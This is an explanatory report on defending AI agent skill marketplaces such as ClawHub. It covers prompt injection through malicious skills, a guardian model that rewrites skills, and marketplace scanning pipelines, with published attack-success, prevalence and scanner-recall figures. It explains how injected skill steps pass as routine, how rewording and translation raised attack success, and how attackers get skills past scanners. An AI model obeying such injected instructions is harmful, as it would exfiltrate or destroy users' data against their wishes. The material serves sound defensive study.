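An instruction hierarchy can make a malicious skill more dangerous. The hierarchy protects the system prompt from outside text, but a skill's text is already part of that prompt. Li and colleagues note that skills get the operator's authority, and that the agent isn't designed to let later user messages override them. A model that follows the hierarchy faithfully may therefore follow a malicious skill's instructions over the user's.

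Ranking skills below the user would help when their instructions conflict. If the user asks to keep a document on the laptop and the skill's instructions are to upload it, the model should follow the user. But many harmful steps don't contradict anything the user said. A user who asks for a new title on a financial report hasn't said whether to send a backup to another server. The skill can present the upload as a routine step, and the ranking gives the model no reason to refuse.

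Older ways of adding tools, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gave the platform more to check. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and under it the model calls operations with typed parameters. Li and colleagues consider these typed calls a partial boundary between instructions and data. A skill instead describes its procedure in free text and can send the agent to other files or web pages for more instructions. A platform can still wrap what a skill fetches, but the skill itself needs a defence that examines what its instructions would do.

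### A second model that rewrites the skill

A platform can put a second model between the skill and the agent. Fujinuma and colleagues tested this arrangement and called the second model a guardian. The static version rewrites each skill once, before the session starts, and the agent receives only the new text. The dynamic version answers the agent's questions during the session, using the skill's documentation.

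The researchers paired 48 malicious instructions from the existing Skill-Inject benchmark with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, to make 139 test cases. They counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the injected action. They measured task completion on only 100 cases, because some attacks destroyed the files needed to judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, and the other two models ran in OpenCode, another coding agent. The guardian always used the same model as the agent.

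| Agent model | Attack success: no guardian | Static | Dynamic | Task completion: no guardian | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |

Both guardians stopped more attacks than written warnings did. A general security policy of 48 rules in Sonnet's system prompt lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning about the exact attack in each case, which no real operator could write in advance, lowered it only to 23.0%. A guardian can remove a malicious instruction before the agent reads it, while a warning relies on the agent to resist it.

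The paper's figures don't show which guardian is better for Sonnet. Its main results give the dynamic version a 12.9% attack success rate, or about 18 cases, but its detailed breakdown counts only ten successes, which would be 7.2%. Either rate is a large drop from 36.0%.

The guardian's prompt contained instructions to help the agent understand the skill and to preserve important technical details, but no explicit security instructions. Fujinuma and colleagues attribute the protection to summarising, which tends to drop text that doesn't belong. Prompting the guardian to look for unauthorised actions might work better, but the guardian might also remove more legitimate steps.

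Summarising fails when the malicious step looks as if it belongs. The static guardian left 17.6% of the injections in place. In one case it rewrote a clumsy line about file permissions as a neatly formatted workflow step, which made it harder for the agent or a human reviewer to spot. The static guardian processes the skill without the user's task, so it can't check whether the user needs a step such as uploading a file to a backup server.

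The dynamic guardian was weakest when the agent asked for everything at once. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with a single question and 2.9% of those with three or more. The guardian's answer to a narrow question, such as how to change a title, is unlikely to include an unrelated step, while its answer to a request for the complete documentation can include the injection. Skills with little legitimate text were also risky, because the injection made up more of the text the guardian summarised.

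Rewording made the attacks more successful. The researchers translated the skills into Spanish and Japanese and used a language model to search for other ways to present the same malicious instructions. They then tested 43 cases that had proved vulnerable to the results of that search, and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The success rate without a guardian rose from 55.8% to 81.4%. The static guardian reduced the rate to 39.5% and the dynamic one to 18.6%.

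The 18.6% doesn't cover adaptive attackers, however, because the search tested its attacks against an agent with no guardian and so couldn't select wording that the guardian would let through. An attacker who could install the same guardian and try again would probably do better. The guardian and agent also used the same model, so they may have failed on the same instructions. The study didn't test a guardian from a different developer.

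The dynamic guardian slows the agent by adding about two model calls per task. It handled 271 questions across the 139 cases, with answers averaging 4,824 characters. Fujinuma and colleagues don't give the added time or price. The static guardian adds neither while the agent works, but an operator would have to rerun it whenever a skill changed.

Rewriting can also damage the skill. The static guardian deleted all 150 supplementary instruction files and tried to merge their contents into SKILL.md. PowerPoint skills lost 58% of their text and Word skills 52%, including details of how to use their software libraries. About half of the rewritten files still referred to documents that no longer existed. Sonnet completed slightly more tasks despite this, but the other two models completed fewer. The dynamic guardian lowered Sonnet's task completion from 58.1% to 39.5% in the 43 vulnerable cases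 with the original wording of the attacks.

The guardian still helped when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model than Sonnet. The attack success rate was 10.1% for the static version and 19.4% for the dynamic one. Task completion with the static version fell from 87.0% to 76.0% because the smaller model left out details that complex tasks needed.

Guardians of this kind suit skills that consist mostly of instructions. They filter documentation, so they offer little protection when an ordinary-looking instruction starts a harmful script. OpenClaw similarly recommends having an agent with no tools, or only read-only ones, summarise untrusted mail and web pages for the main agent. That summary can carry an injection too, so the main agent should receive it as untrusted text.

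### Checking every path

An operator can find unwrapped paths with harmless test strings. First, list every way text can reach the model. The list should include at least these paths:

- chat messages, channel names and attachments
- emails and webhooks
- web fetch, web search and the browser
- files in the workspace, including memory files
- output from shell commands, both immediate and delayed
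- SKILL.md, supplementary skill files and script output
- messages that start scheduled jobs, and the results those jobs return
- replies from other agents and from connected tool servers

The tester should then send a different nonsense word through each path, such as "marigold-17" in an email and "marigold-18" in the output of a shell command. The tester should also load the same test web page with web fetch, the browser and a shell command, because the February audit found that results depended on the tool. This check can use the installation set up for the refusal tests.

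The tester should look for each word in the request that the platform sends to the model. The model's reply isn't good evidence, because a model can describe unwrapped text as untrusted or fail to mention a wrapper that was present. For each path, the tester should record whether the word had markers on both sides, what source label it had, whether a warning came with it, and whether it appeared in a system message, a user message or a tool result. A second string that contains a copy of the platform's own marker will show whether the code replaces imitations.

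The tester should check for the label again after the platform has summarised the conversation, after a background command has finished and after a scheduled job has reported back, because earlier versions of OpenClaw lost the label at these points. The check takes little work and is worth repeating after an update. For example, the wrapper on the Grok search path was missing in one February release and present in another a few versions later.

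The user's own messages and the skills the operator has decided to trust should arrive without a wrapper, because they are instructions. The record should distinguish these paths from those the platform fails to wrap. Where the platform fails to wrap a path, the operator can switch to a tool that wraps its output, or close the path. If neither is possible, any agent that reads from the path should have only the tools the operator would let a stranger use.

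## Reviewing skills before users can install them

In early February 2026, ClawHub still required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least one week old. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. According to The Hacker News, 335 of them belonged to a single campaign known as ClawHavoc.

ClawHavoc relied mainly on deceiving users. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools, Google Workspace connections or ClawHub's own software under slightly misspelt names. Their professional-looking documentation listed a prerequisite for the user to install, which was malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect data such as browser passwords and wallet keys. On Windows it was a trojan that recorded keystrokes.

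The malware was on outside sites, so a skill needed to contain little more than text and a link. A virus scan of the package could find nothing, and the agent's refusals gave no protection if the user ran the installer by hand. Koi also found skills that hid a back door inside working code, and a package scan is more likely to catch those.

Steinberger's first countermeasure was a button for reporting skills. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and by default ClawHub hid any skill that more than three users had reported. But somebody had to recognise the malware first, possibly after installing it. Anyone with four accounts could also hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

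### The VirusTotal scan of February 2026

Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported on 9 February that OpenClaw had connected ClawHub to VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the process in these steps:

1. ClawHub packed the skill into a ZIP archive, together with a file that held the publisher's details and the version history. It used the same compression and timestamps every time, because otherwise two archives of the same files could differ.
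2. It computed a SHA-256 hash of the archive, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
3. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had already analysed that archive, the result came back immediately.
4. If not, ClawHub uploaded the whole archive for a fresh scan.
5. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool that runs on Google's Gemini model, read the package, starting with SKILL.md and continuing to the scripts and other files it mentioned. It summarised what the code did, such as downloading and running other programs, reading sensitive data or steering the agent into unsafe behaviour.
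6. ClawHub acted on the verdict. It approved a benign skill automatically, left a suspicious one available with a warning, and blocked downloads of a malicious one.
7. It scanned every active skill again each day, in case a clean one had become malicious.

The hash lookup is of little use for a new skill. The archive includes the publisher's details, so even an exact copy of a known malicious skill gets a new hash when somebody else uploads it. The review therefore relied mostly on the fresh scan and Code Insight. VirusTotal already protected Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but only through hash lookups. OpenClaw presented uploading whole packages as an improvement on that.

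ClawHub approved a skill without requiring human review if one language model classified it as benign. It scanned skills after publishing them, so a malicious skill could be public before the scan finished.

In its announcement, OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan didn't mean a skill was safe and that "a carefully crafted prompt injection payload won't show up in a threat database." Code Insight does look for manipulative instructions, but the result depends on how the model interprets the text.

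### How ClawScan became the judge

OpenClaw also built its own reviewer. The first version was a Codex agent prompted to look for risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guides. ClawHub's *Changelog Generator* (2026) shows an early verdict, dated 10 March. The model, gpt-5-mini, rated the skill benign with high confidence because the skill only ran local commands to build a changelog and had no network access. It also flagged the skill's undeclared dependency on the program git.

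By mid-2026 this reviewer was called ClawScan, and OpenClaw described it as a Codex agent that received the results of three other scanners: a set of static rules that search a skill's text for known risky patterns, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model's reading of the skill to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions, risky dependencies and code that doesn't match the skill's stated purpose. ClawScan weighed these results together with the skill's origin and moderation history and gave the final verdict.

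The scanners rarely agreed. In the results OpenClaw published for 67,453 skills, 81.9% of the positive findings came from one scanner without agreement from another. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. Blocking every skill that SkillSpector flagged would have removed almost half of ClawHub's catalogue, so OpenClaw made SkillSpector's findings advisory. ClawScan rated one skill suspicious rather than malicious even though it had 173 of these findings.

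ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206, and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before rating the skills, so these counts don't establish that VirusTotal is the better detector. The two scanners also check for different things. SkillSpector will flag a skill that can delete a company's files, even though it may be a legitimate administration tool, because the user should know it has that ability.

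OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the July documentation for the open-source version, includes sample output in which scanners rated the same skill differently. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote the skill as a test. It is presented as a way to summarise a spreadsheet file, but it also prints the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. SkillSpector reported one high-severity finding and advised caution, while a scanner from Cisco found nothing and rated the skill safe.

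VirusTotal's role shrank over the year. OpenClaw's first public release of ClawScan needed a VirusTotal key to reproduce ClawHub's scan. By July the matching configuration listed only SkillSpector and the static rules, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. ClawHub's audit pages still showed VirusTotal results that month, but OpenClaw's *Security Audits* described them as telemetry, meaning supporting information for ClawScan. By September, OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a Tencent scanner that checks a skill's instructions for patterns linked to vulnerabilities. On 25 November the documentation listed SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis, and no longer mentioned VirusTotal as part of the audit, without giving a reason.

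OpenClaw had moved from a service with a large malware database towards tools that assess whether a skill makes sense. These tools are suited to detecting attacks written in ordinary language. But SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan can all rely on language models, so they may make the same mistakes, and ClawScan may also give weight to wrong results from the other two.

### What happens to an upload now

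As of 25 November 2026, a new skill passes through the following checks.

ClawHub first confirms that the account may publish under the chosen owner's name and validates the skill's metadata and files. The one-week minimum age for GitHub accounts seems to have increased, since a third-party guide on ClawHub from April quotes an error message with a 14-day requirement. OpenClaw's *0.19.0* (2026), the June release notes for ClawHub's command-line tool, shows that ClawHub was still looking up account ages. An age limit slows an attacker who needs a new account after every ban, but not one who prepared accounts in advance.

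OpenClaw has loosened its file rules since July, when it accepted only text-based files and limited the whole package to 50 MB. Its *Skill format* now allows regular files of any type within the same limit, but excludes hidden files and links to other locations. The scanners receive the complete package, but not all of them can read every file in it. For example, A.I.G version 0.2.1 can't inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it until Tencent supplies a fix. Rejecting these skills closes a gap in scanning and puts little burden on honest publishers, who can normally include the readable source instead.

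Publishers also have to declare what a skill needs. For example, if a skill for the task manager Todoist uses an access key, its header should name that key, and the review flags the skill if its code refers to a key the header doesn't list. The header can also list software to install through one of four standard package managers. This helps against the ClawHavoc method, because a skill that declares its dependencies has less reason to send the user to an unknown download site. Publishers can't label their skills "official", "verified" or "trusted" in the topic field.

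ClawHub then stores the release as pending and runs the security checks on that exact package. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, users can't find, install or download the release until the checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish it. In February, ClawHub still scanned releases after publishing them. In July, OpenClaw said only that new releases "may" stay out of the install pages until review finished.

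ClawScan makes the final judgement. Its main test is coherence, or whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. For example, access to a user's social media account would be suspicious in a skill for converting units, but not in one that needs it to post there. The model acting as judge must return a receipt identifying the files it inspected, and the check fails if the receipt is missing or inconsistent. This makes it harder for the model to approve a file it never opened.

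ClawScan reviews skills by reading them. According to ClawHub's audit page for one skill, *Clawdhub Submit*, in May, ClawScan did not run the skill. This kind of review therefore can't check what a staged attack will fetch later.

Users see the result as two ratings. The audit status serves as advice and can be Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, or Pending or Error if there is no result. The risk level, from Low to High, describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. OpenClaw gives the example of a publishing skill rated Review and Medium because it does what it claims but acts through the user's account. Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings, so a skill rated Pass may still have hidden ones.

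The table shows how the role of each part changed.

| Part of the review | February 2026 | Mid-2026 | 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uploads | Published while the scan ran | Might stay out of install pages until review finished | Not installable until the checks pass |
| VirusTotal | Malicious verdict blocked downloads | Advised ClawScan | No longer listed in the audit |
| Static rules | Not in the announced process | Could keep a skill hidden in May; only advised by July | Still run, but only advise |
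| SkillSpector | Not in use | Advised | Advises |
| A.I.G | Not in use | Added by September; advised | Advises, but its limits led to a ban on compiled Python |
| ClawScan | Not in the announced process | Gave the final verdict | Gives the final verdict; malicious means no publication |
| User reports | More than three hid a skill | One signal for staff review | Can lead to review; no stated threshold |
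| Publisher holds | Not in the announced process | Could hide current and future skills | The same, plus automatic action against accounts |

### Publisher rules, holds and appeals

Rejecting one skill does little to stop its publisher from uploading another the next day, so ClawHub also has rules for accounts. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, from June 2026, prohibits disguised install commands, undeclared requirements for passwords or keys, and downloaded scripts that run before the user has a clear chance to review them. ClawHavoc depended on practices of this kind. The rules also cover misuse of the marketplace, such as inflating download numbers, publishing hundreds of near-identical skills or opening new accounts to avoid a ban. They allow large catalogues if the skills are different, maintained and in real use, and security tools if they serve authorised work.

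After a severe finding, ClawHub can place a hold on a skill or on its publisher. A publisher hold can hide the publisher's existing and future skills until the issue is reviewed. Only an administrator can lift a publisher hold, according to OpenClaw's staff guide, *clawhub moderation*. In May, lifting the hold didn't restore skills that the static rules still rated malicious. A ban revokes the publisher's access tokens and hides all their skills. If an administrator reverses the ban, the skills return but the old tokens remain invalid.

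Some action against accounts has become automatic. The June version of OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* described bans and holds but no automatic process for them. By November, OpenClaw was checking for signals of publisher abuse every day. An account whose signals reach the threshold for a possible ban can get an automatic warning. If the next eligible scan after the deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may act without a staff decision. Lower-confidence signals don't count towards this. The warning matters for honest publishers because a mistaken ban could lose them every skill they have published instead of one release, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee a warning in cases of obvious abuse.

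User reports are still the main way to catch problems that the scanners missed. When Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. A report should describe a specific problem, such as a misleading description or a suspicious installation step, and users who abuse the reporting system risk action against their own accounts. Users should report weaknesses in a skill's own code to its author, because ClawHub doesn't repair third-party skills.

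Publishers have gained better ways to challenge a mistake. In February they had to send an email. By May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* described a command for requesting another scan, and by June banned users who could no longer sign in could use a form. A publisher whose release was rated malicious can now download the stored scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. The command-line tool shows the status of a held upload and where to get help, but it doesn't repeat the checks or release the upload.

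### Open marketplaces and approved catalogues

ClawHub lets almost anyone publish skills, then decides which ones users can install. Skills.sh displays outside audits, which help people who read them before installing a skill. The audits don't protect an agent that installs a skill by command without opening its page, unless the operator makes the audit result a condition of installation.

Publishers' own descriptions can be useful. Prompt Security's *Claw Release*, a skills.sh listing for the security firm's internal release tool, lists the programs and credentials the skill needs and warns that it publishes releases and changes a code repository. It also tells maintainers to run it only from a trusted copy. But a malicious publisher can write an equally careful description. ClawHub tries to solve this with Skill Cards, which follow a format from NVIDIA and state who published a skill, where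 it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says it verifies these details itself.

A company can instead run its own catalogue and admit only the skills it has approved, so unreviewed skills are unavailable by default. This also makes review manageable. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need about 4,250 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to look once at the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, while a company that uses 30 skills needs five hours. Its staff also know what the company wants each skill to do, so they can reject a feature that is legitimate elsewhere but that the company doesn't need.

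Approving a skill has to include checking it. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a marketplace for Claude add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February. In August it began scanning the add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Smaller customers have to read the code themselves. A ten-person company may therefore have a private catalogue that looks controlled but contains skills nobody has checked.

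Such a company can do some of the scanning itself. ClawScan is free, runs its scanners in an isolated container by default and includes a configuration that matched ClawHub's production review as of July 2026. An operator can add scanners from other firms, including Cisco and Snyk. For skills from ClawHub, using a different scanner adds more than running the same configuration again.

Anyone can run ClawScan, including an adaptive attacker, who can wait to publish a skill until it passes. Since June, ClawHub has also accepted local packages for scanning before publication. These features help honest publishers find mistakes early and let researchers improve the scanners, but an operator should assume that a determined attacker has already seen the skill pass.

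### Choosing a review policy

An open marketplace should review skills before listing them, because a user can install a skill in seconds and a later takedown doesn't recover a stolen password. Review delays honest publishers, including when they have urgent fixes. For plugins, a related type of add-on, OpenClaw's automated publishing process waits up to 30 minutes by default. ClawHub also treats a timeout as a reason not to publish, so a check that doesn't finish can block an honest skill. Even small skills can time out. OpenClaw's diagnostic tests include a skill with a single file of less than 8 kilobytes that had timed out in production. A marketplace with this rule should tell publishers whether their skill failed the review or the review didn't finish, and should automatically retry unfinished reviews.

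Blocking is harder to justify as the evidence gets weaker. In OpenClaw's data, blocking only the skills rated malicious would remove 0.3% of the catalogue, while blocking suspicious ones too would remove 38%. Even a small error rate matters when malicious skills are rare. If a rule wrongly blocked 1% of the skills that ClawScan didn't rate malicious, it would block about 670, more than three times the 206 it was meant to block.

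Warnings do less damage to an honest publisher, but they leave the decision to the user and lose their effect when more than a third of all skills carry one. A separate risk level lets a publisher acknowledge that a mail skill has a lot of power without having users treat it as probable malware. An operator who installs from ClawHub could let agents install only skills with a status of Pass and a low risk level, and have a person read the findings for anything else. This rule still admits any malicious skill that the audit misses, so it is suitable only where the agent's permissions limit the damage.

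Automated review is the only practical way to check the thousands of releases ClawHub processes each day. It also applies the same procedure at any hour and, when it works, barely delays honest publishers. Human review is slower and more expensive, and good documentation can fool reviewers, as it fooled ClawHavoc's victims. Human reviewers are most useful when the scanners disagree, when a publisher appeals, and before a ban that would remove a whole catalogue. In a private catalogue, a person can approve every skill, and should read its scripts and supplementary files as well as SKILL.md. The approval should name the exact version they read.

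## Measuring what marketplace review misses

An operator who relies on marketplace review needs to know how many malicious skills it misses. Some researchers search marketplaces for harmful skills that users can still install. Others run scanners on skills they already know to be malicious or harmless. Both kinds of study produce percentages that are easy to misread.

### Why the prevalence figures differ

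Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from 0.16% to more than a third, mainly because the studies counted different things.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that don't require a security review. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, but put the true rate at 23% to 30% because their classifier's verdicts varied between runs. Their definition of a vulnerability covers both code that steals data and careless code, such as an installation step that accepts any version of a package. The method can't distinguish malice from negligence. About 5.2% of the skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers say strongly suggests malicious intent, but they rated the patterns in advance and didn't establish the intent behind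 each skill.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, counted only skills they had caught misbehaving. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented site. Two researchers then compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One actor had produced 85 of the 157 by imitating well-known brands.

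Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh on 5 February. It found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of them and a critical issue, such as malicious code, prompt injection or a download from a suspicious source, in 13.4%. Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 skills, or 1.9%. In its headline, Snyk wrongly describes all 1,467 skills with any flaw as malicious payloads.

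| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by human review | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by observed behaviour | 0.16% |

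An insecure skill has an exploitable weakness. A suspicious skill has a feature that a reviewer should check, and a malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. Far more skills can be rated suspicious than malicious. In *After the Party* (2026), a study of 65,175 ClawHub listings, the marketplace's language-model scanner had rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

The measured share of malicious skills varies by marketplace and month. Koi Security's 12% figure comes from ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, which accounted for nearly all the malicious skills counted. One attacker with a script can raise the rate within days, and a clean-up can lower it as quickly.

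The share of skills that a scanner flags is a poor substitute for any of these counts. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. All five flagged the same skill in only 33 cases, and at least four did so in no more than a couple of hundred. A marketplace could report a very different level of danger just by changing scanners.

### Recall, false positives and rare attacks

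Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. A reviewer looking at a flagged skill also needs to know the chance that it is malicious, which depends on both rates and on how common malicious skills are.

Suppose a marketplace runs a scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on the 98,380 skills. These rates are assumed, and are better than most of the measured ones below.

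| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 141 | 16 | 157 |
| Harmless | 982 | 97,241 | 98,223 |

The scanner flags 1,123 skills, of which 141 are malicious, or one in eight. With M malicious skills, B harmless ones, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

share of flagged skills that are malicious = rM / (rM + fB).

Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by more than 600 to one, so most flagged skills are harmless even when the false positive rate f is low. For half of the flagged skills to be malicious, f would have to fall to about 0.14%.

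The scan still reduces the share of malicious skills, from about one in 630 before it to about one in 6,000 among those that pass. This helps a user who picks a skill at random, but gives little protection against an attacker who has adjusted a skill until it passes.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. When they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the tests missed about 78 malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that hadn't fired within the time limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't establish how many of these were malicious, but if one in ten were, the same extrapolation would add about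 385 more.

If the true number of malicious skills were higher, a larger share of the scanner's flags would be correct, but it would also miss more malicious skills. With 1,570 malicious skills instead of 157, the same scanner would catch 1,413 and miss 157. It would also wrongly flag 968 harmless skills, so most flagged skills would be malicious.

### How MalSkillBench tested scanners

Measuring recall requires known malicious skills, but those found in marketplaces are too alike to make a good test. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected for MalSkillBench, 81% came from two accounts and 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The researchers therefore had a language model plant a wider range of attacks in copies of legitimate skills, which added 3,214 more. Another 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

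Each generated skill was tested in a sandbox, where a coding agent received an ordinary request that suited the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded network connections, file access and the programs that started. A skill entered the benchmark if this record contained an expected sign of the attack, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the attack had occurred.

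The labels are better supported for code than for instructions. Planted code leaves traces such as a connection to a particular server, while a planted instruction may only change what the agent writes, so its label depends mainly on the model's judgement. Guo and colleagues also accepted an instruction attack if the agent recognised and refused it, so the label means that the skill contains a recognisable attack, not necessarily that the attack worked. Two reviewers checked 300 generated skills and disputed none of the labels. The reviewers read the files of the 703 real skills instead of running them.

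The harmless set was the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The table gives results for all 12 scanner configurations. A dash means the paper's text doesn't break down the result by type of attack.

| Scanner | Recall, code attacks | Recall, instruction attacks | Recall, all attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 23.4% |
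| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 99.2% | 74.8% | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | – | – | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | – | – | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 46.9% | 18.7% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | – | – | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry, fixed rules | – | – | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | – | – | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard, fixed rules | – | – | 18.6% | 5.7% |
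| SkillScan | – | – | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | – | – | 8.7% | 21.5% |

No scanner combined high recall with few false positives. At Sentry's rates, a scan of the 98,380 skills would catch about 154 of the 157 malicious ones but wrongly flag about 23,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious. At VirusTotal's rates, it would catch about 34 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 98 harmless ones. These comparisons are rough because popular skills may have more of the features that cause false alarms. VirusTotal's false-positive rate may also look lower than it is, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal.

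Most scanners detected instruction attacks less reliably than code attacks. Sentry, the strongest scanner, still caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, although the paper's abstract says the strongest scanner collapses on them. The large drops were in other tools. AI-Infra-Guard matters most to ClawHub's users because ClawScan now uses it, under the name A.I.G, as an advisory input. It caught only 35.8% of attacks that insert biased or false content into the agent's answers. Legitimate skills also tell the agent how to write its answers, so the scanner has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's purpose. The benchmark didn't include SkillSpector or ClawScan, so it doesn't measure ClawHub's whole review.

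The scanners ranked very differently on the 703 real skills. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of the real skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials. An operator who tested only on past attacks would choose a scanner that detects those attacks well but could still miss other kinds.

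Adding tools from neighbouring fields didn't help. Guo and colleagues tried five scanners for malicious software packages and six defences against prompt injection, alone and in pairs. When a flag from either tool counted, some pairs caught every malicious skill, but they also flagged nearly every harmless one. Requiring both tools to agree removed the false positives for a few pairs, but those pairs then caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. Many skills are harmful only because their code or instructions don't fit the advertised task, and combining a verdict on the code with a verdict on the text can't reveal that mismatch.

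### One scanner, five results

A scanner's recall also depends on the test. Cisco's Skill Scanner had very different results in two other studies. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, tested scanners on skills from sources it had kept apart from its training data. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills held back for the final test.

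| Study | Cisco configuration | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local behavioural analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Default, flagged by number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |

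Part of the difference comes from the threshold. If a tester requires fewer alerts to count a skill as flagged, recall and false positives both rise. The samples and configurations also differed. A language model improved recall in one study and reduced it in another, so readers can infer little about a product's performance from "uses AI analysis" on its page.

Vendors' own test results can differ even more from independent ones. Snyk reported 90% to 100% recall for its critical-level detectors on confirmed malicious skills, with no false positives on 100 popular skills. Snyk developed its detection categories from real malicious skills, so testing on such skills favours its detectors, and MalSkillBench contains many attacks of other kinds. Zero false positives in 100 skills is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms on the 98,380 skills.

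### Harmful skills that passed review in 2026

The security firm Trail of Bits reported in June 2026, in *The sorry state of skill distribution*, that it got its own test skills past ClawHub's review, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners connected to skills.sh.

Real attackers also got through. Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences, and found five harmful skills that users could still install. Two posed as assistants for traders and led to malware that steals data from Macs. Their setup instructions followed the pattern of ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different program. In mid-May, one had a Pass from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. A third skill included a file too large for many scanners. The security firm JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available two months later.

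A fourth skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator bought a new token cheaply before giving the agents any. This scheme needed no malware, and a malware scanner has little to find because the skill openly moves cryptocurrency. The fifth skill relied on content that its publisher could change after installation.

Calculating a miss rate from five skills requires a count of all the harmful skills on the marketplace. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) identified 82 skills in live marketplaces that hid harmful behaviour behind useful functions. It counted openly offensive security tools separately because attackers and companies testing their own systems can both use them.

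### Why scanners miss them

Marketplace review can miss attacks because scanners don't always read the whole skill. Reading long files with a language model is expensive, so a scanner may shorten a file or skip it. This creates a coverage gap if the scanner then reports the skill as clean. ClawHub now requires ClawScan to list the files it inspected, but the list helps only if the model received each file in full. Operators running ClawScan should confirm that it did.

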